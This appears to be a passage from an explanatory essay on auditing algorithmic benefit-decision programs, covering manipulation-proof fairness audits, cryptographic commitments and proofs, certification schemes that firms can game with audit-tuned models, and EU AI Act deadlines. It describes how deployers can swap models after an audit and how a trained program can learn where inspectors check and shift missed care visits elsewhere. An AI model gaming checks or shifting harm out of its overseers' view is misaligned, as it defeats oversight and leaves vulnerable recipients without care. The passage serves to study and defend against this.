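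A regulator could apply the same idea to a floor by training a program on the checked cases to predict who falls below the floor, then sending inspectors to a fresh random sample of the people the program flags. The fresh sample is necessary because a search through thousands of groups will find some that look neglected by chance. The method can't find groups defined by something that nobody recorded, such as having no visitors. Collecting more characteristics helps, but it further reduces people's privacy.

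### When the model changes after the audit

An accurate audit can be out of date within a week if the agency changes its program. Suppose an auditor without access to the agency's log asks for decisions on 100 of the 200 people in a village, chosen at random, and finds that the program approved all of them. The agency then switches to a program that still approves those 100 people but refuses the rest. Every answer the auditor collected is still correct, but the approval rate for the village is now 50 percent.

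*Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) calls an estimate manipulation-proof if it would be within a chosen margin of the true value for any program of an agreed type that gives the same answers to the auditor's questions. The paper estimates demographic parity, the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions, but the definition also works for other measures.

The number of questions this takes depends on the type of program. Suppose the agency must approve everyone below some income and refuse everyone above it, but the auditor doesn't know the cutoff. If the cutoff lies between €0 and €10,240 a month, the auditor can ask about an income in the middle of the range, discard the half that the answer rules out, and repeat. Ten questions narrow the range to €10. The agency then can't change any decision outside that €10 range without contradicting an answer or breaking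 the agreed rule.

Yan and Zhang found the best deterministic method for choosing questions, but it takes too much computation to be practical. They designed a randomised method that needs a comparable number of questions and is practical if the auditor has good tools for fitting models of the type being audited. Manipulation-proof estimates can require more questions than ordinary ones, and a very flexible program leaves far more room to change the answers to questions the auditor didn't ask.

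Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much room remains. Let N be the number of decisions that a company could reverse to widen the gap between two groups, B the number of decisions the auditor can check, and s the size of the larger group. A company with an unlimited choice of programs can always widen the gap by at least

(N − B) / s.

Suppose each group has 500 people and the company approves 250 in each. It could widen the gap by refusing the 250 approved people in one group and approving the 250 refused people in the other, so N is 500. If the auditor checks 200 of those 500 decisions, the company can still reverse the other 300 and open a gap of 60 percentage points. A random sample of 200 people would include only about 100 of those decisions, so the company could open a gap of about 80 percentage points.

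In experiments with real datasets and ordinary models, Verma and colleagues found less room for manipulation than in this worst case, and larger audits reduced it further. They also describe an earlier proof that no way of choosing questions beats random sampling against a sufficiently flexible program. In practice, regulators should avoid relying on a few answers from before the program goes into use. A regulator with a complete log can test every real decision as it happens.

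### Proving which model made the decision

An agency may refuse to hand over its program because the firm that sold it wants to keep it secret. Cryptography can partly solve this. The firm publishes a commitment, a code that fixes the program without revealing it. For each decision, the firm then supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which lets anyone verify that the committed program produced the result without learning anything else about the program. This prevents the firm from passing the audit with one program and using another for the real decisions.

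These proofs take a lot of computation, though they are improving. *FairZK* (2025) describes a system that proved a fairness property of a model in 343 seconds. The model had 47 million parameters, or adjustable numbers, whereas current language models have billions. The system avoided much of the work by measuring fairness from the parameters and summary information about the inputs, without running the model on a dataset.

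Even a valid proof of a model's performance on audit data may not show how it performs on other cases. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) showed that a firm that knows the audit data before it commits to a model can pass with a model that performs badly elsewhere. One of their models was over 99 percent accurate on the audit data and less than 30 percent accurate on new cases of the same kind. Six of nine recent certification schemes they examined were at least partly vulnerable.

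Luck and colleagues recommend testing on data that is independent of both the model and its training. In practice, the firm should commit to its program before the auditor draws new cases, as with the lottery for recipients. Cryptography then proves that the approved program made each decision, but not that the information about a recipient was true or that a carer arrived.

### Whether to feed results back into training

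A program needs data on which visits were missed to learn how to prevent them, but it can also learn from that data where inspectors look. Suppose the program chooses between a reliable contractor and a cheaper one that often misses visits. If it learns from checks made mostly in town, it will send the reliable contractor there and the cheaper one to the country. If the reliable contractor has a fixed number of carers, some of them will move from the country to the town, and the checks will have shifted missed visits from the town to the country.

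Keeping the results out of training avoids this, but then nothing trains the program to prefer the reliable contractor anywhere. Random checks make feedback much safer because they give the program no pattern to learn. If some people must be checked more often than others, the agency can correct for this by dividing each penalty by the person's chance of being checked, as in the Horvitz–Thompson weighting described earlier. In the town and country example, the training penalty would be 333 for a violation found in town and 7,000 for one found in the country. The average penalty for neglect is then 200 in both places. However, a few very large penalties can make training unstable.

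A regulator should also keep some results out of training to test whether the program has really improved. It might feed back the results of 150 of its 200 checks and reserve the other 50. The reserved checks are a weaker test than the full 200, since 50 clean results rule out only violation rates of about 6 percent or more. They have to be new each time. Luck and colleagues conclude that an audit is unlikely to be secure if it reuses test data that the model's owner has largely learned.

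If a reserved check finds someone without care, the regulator can't ethically leave them without it to keep the check secret. It has to tell the agency, which then learns something about where the check took place. The agency can fix the case by hand and leave it out of the training data, but the regulator would have to verify that it did.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers many systems of this kind. Its list of high-risk uses, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes systems that public authorities, or others acting on their behalf, use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. A program that sets hours of publicly funded home care would probably count as high-risk.

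Guidance from the European Commission excludes some related tools, such as a system that only recommends which office or official should assess an application. Such a tool could still contribute to shortfalls, for instance by sending all applications from one district to an understaffed office.

Requirements for high-risk systems include risk management, data quality, technical documentation, automatic logging and human oversight. Public bodies that use these systems must also assess the effects on fundamental rights. These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) identifies the omnibus as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, and Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that it entered into force on July 27, 2026.

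The final text from the Council of the European Union (2026) sets these dates:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| September 2, 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidance on monitoring systems after release |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk duties begin for systems that decide on public benefits |
| August 2, 2030 | Deadline for older systems intended for public authorities |

A system in use before December 2027 becomes subject to the duties before 2030 if its design changes significantly. The authority and its supplier therefore have some reason to delay major changes, including improvements.

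The Omnibus also lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They can't give other parties access to the sensitive data, and they must delete it once they have corrected the bias. An outside auditor who wanted the same data to search for neglected groups would presumably need a different legal basis.

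A provider can also avoid most of the duties by concluding that its system, though on the high-risk list, poses no significant risk. As with New York's hiring law, an interested party makes the first judgement. But the EU provider must document its reasons, register the system in a public database and show the assessment to national authorities on request. Systems that profile individuals cannot use the exemption, and these include many programs that decide on benefits.

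The Act regulates how organisations build and use these systems, and leaves the level of benefits to other laws. An authority could therefore keep perfect logs even if every benefit it assigned was too low. The Act also does not require random checks of what recipients receive, so a member state that wants to verify a floor would have to add them itself.
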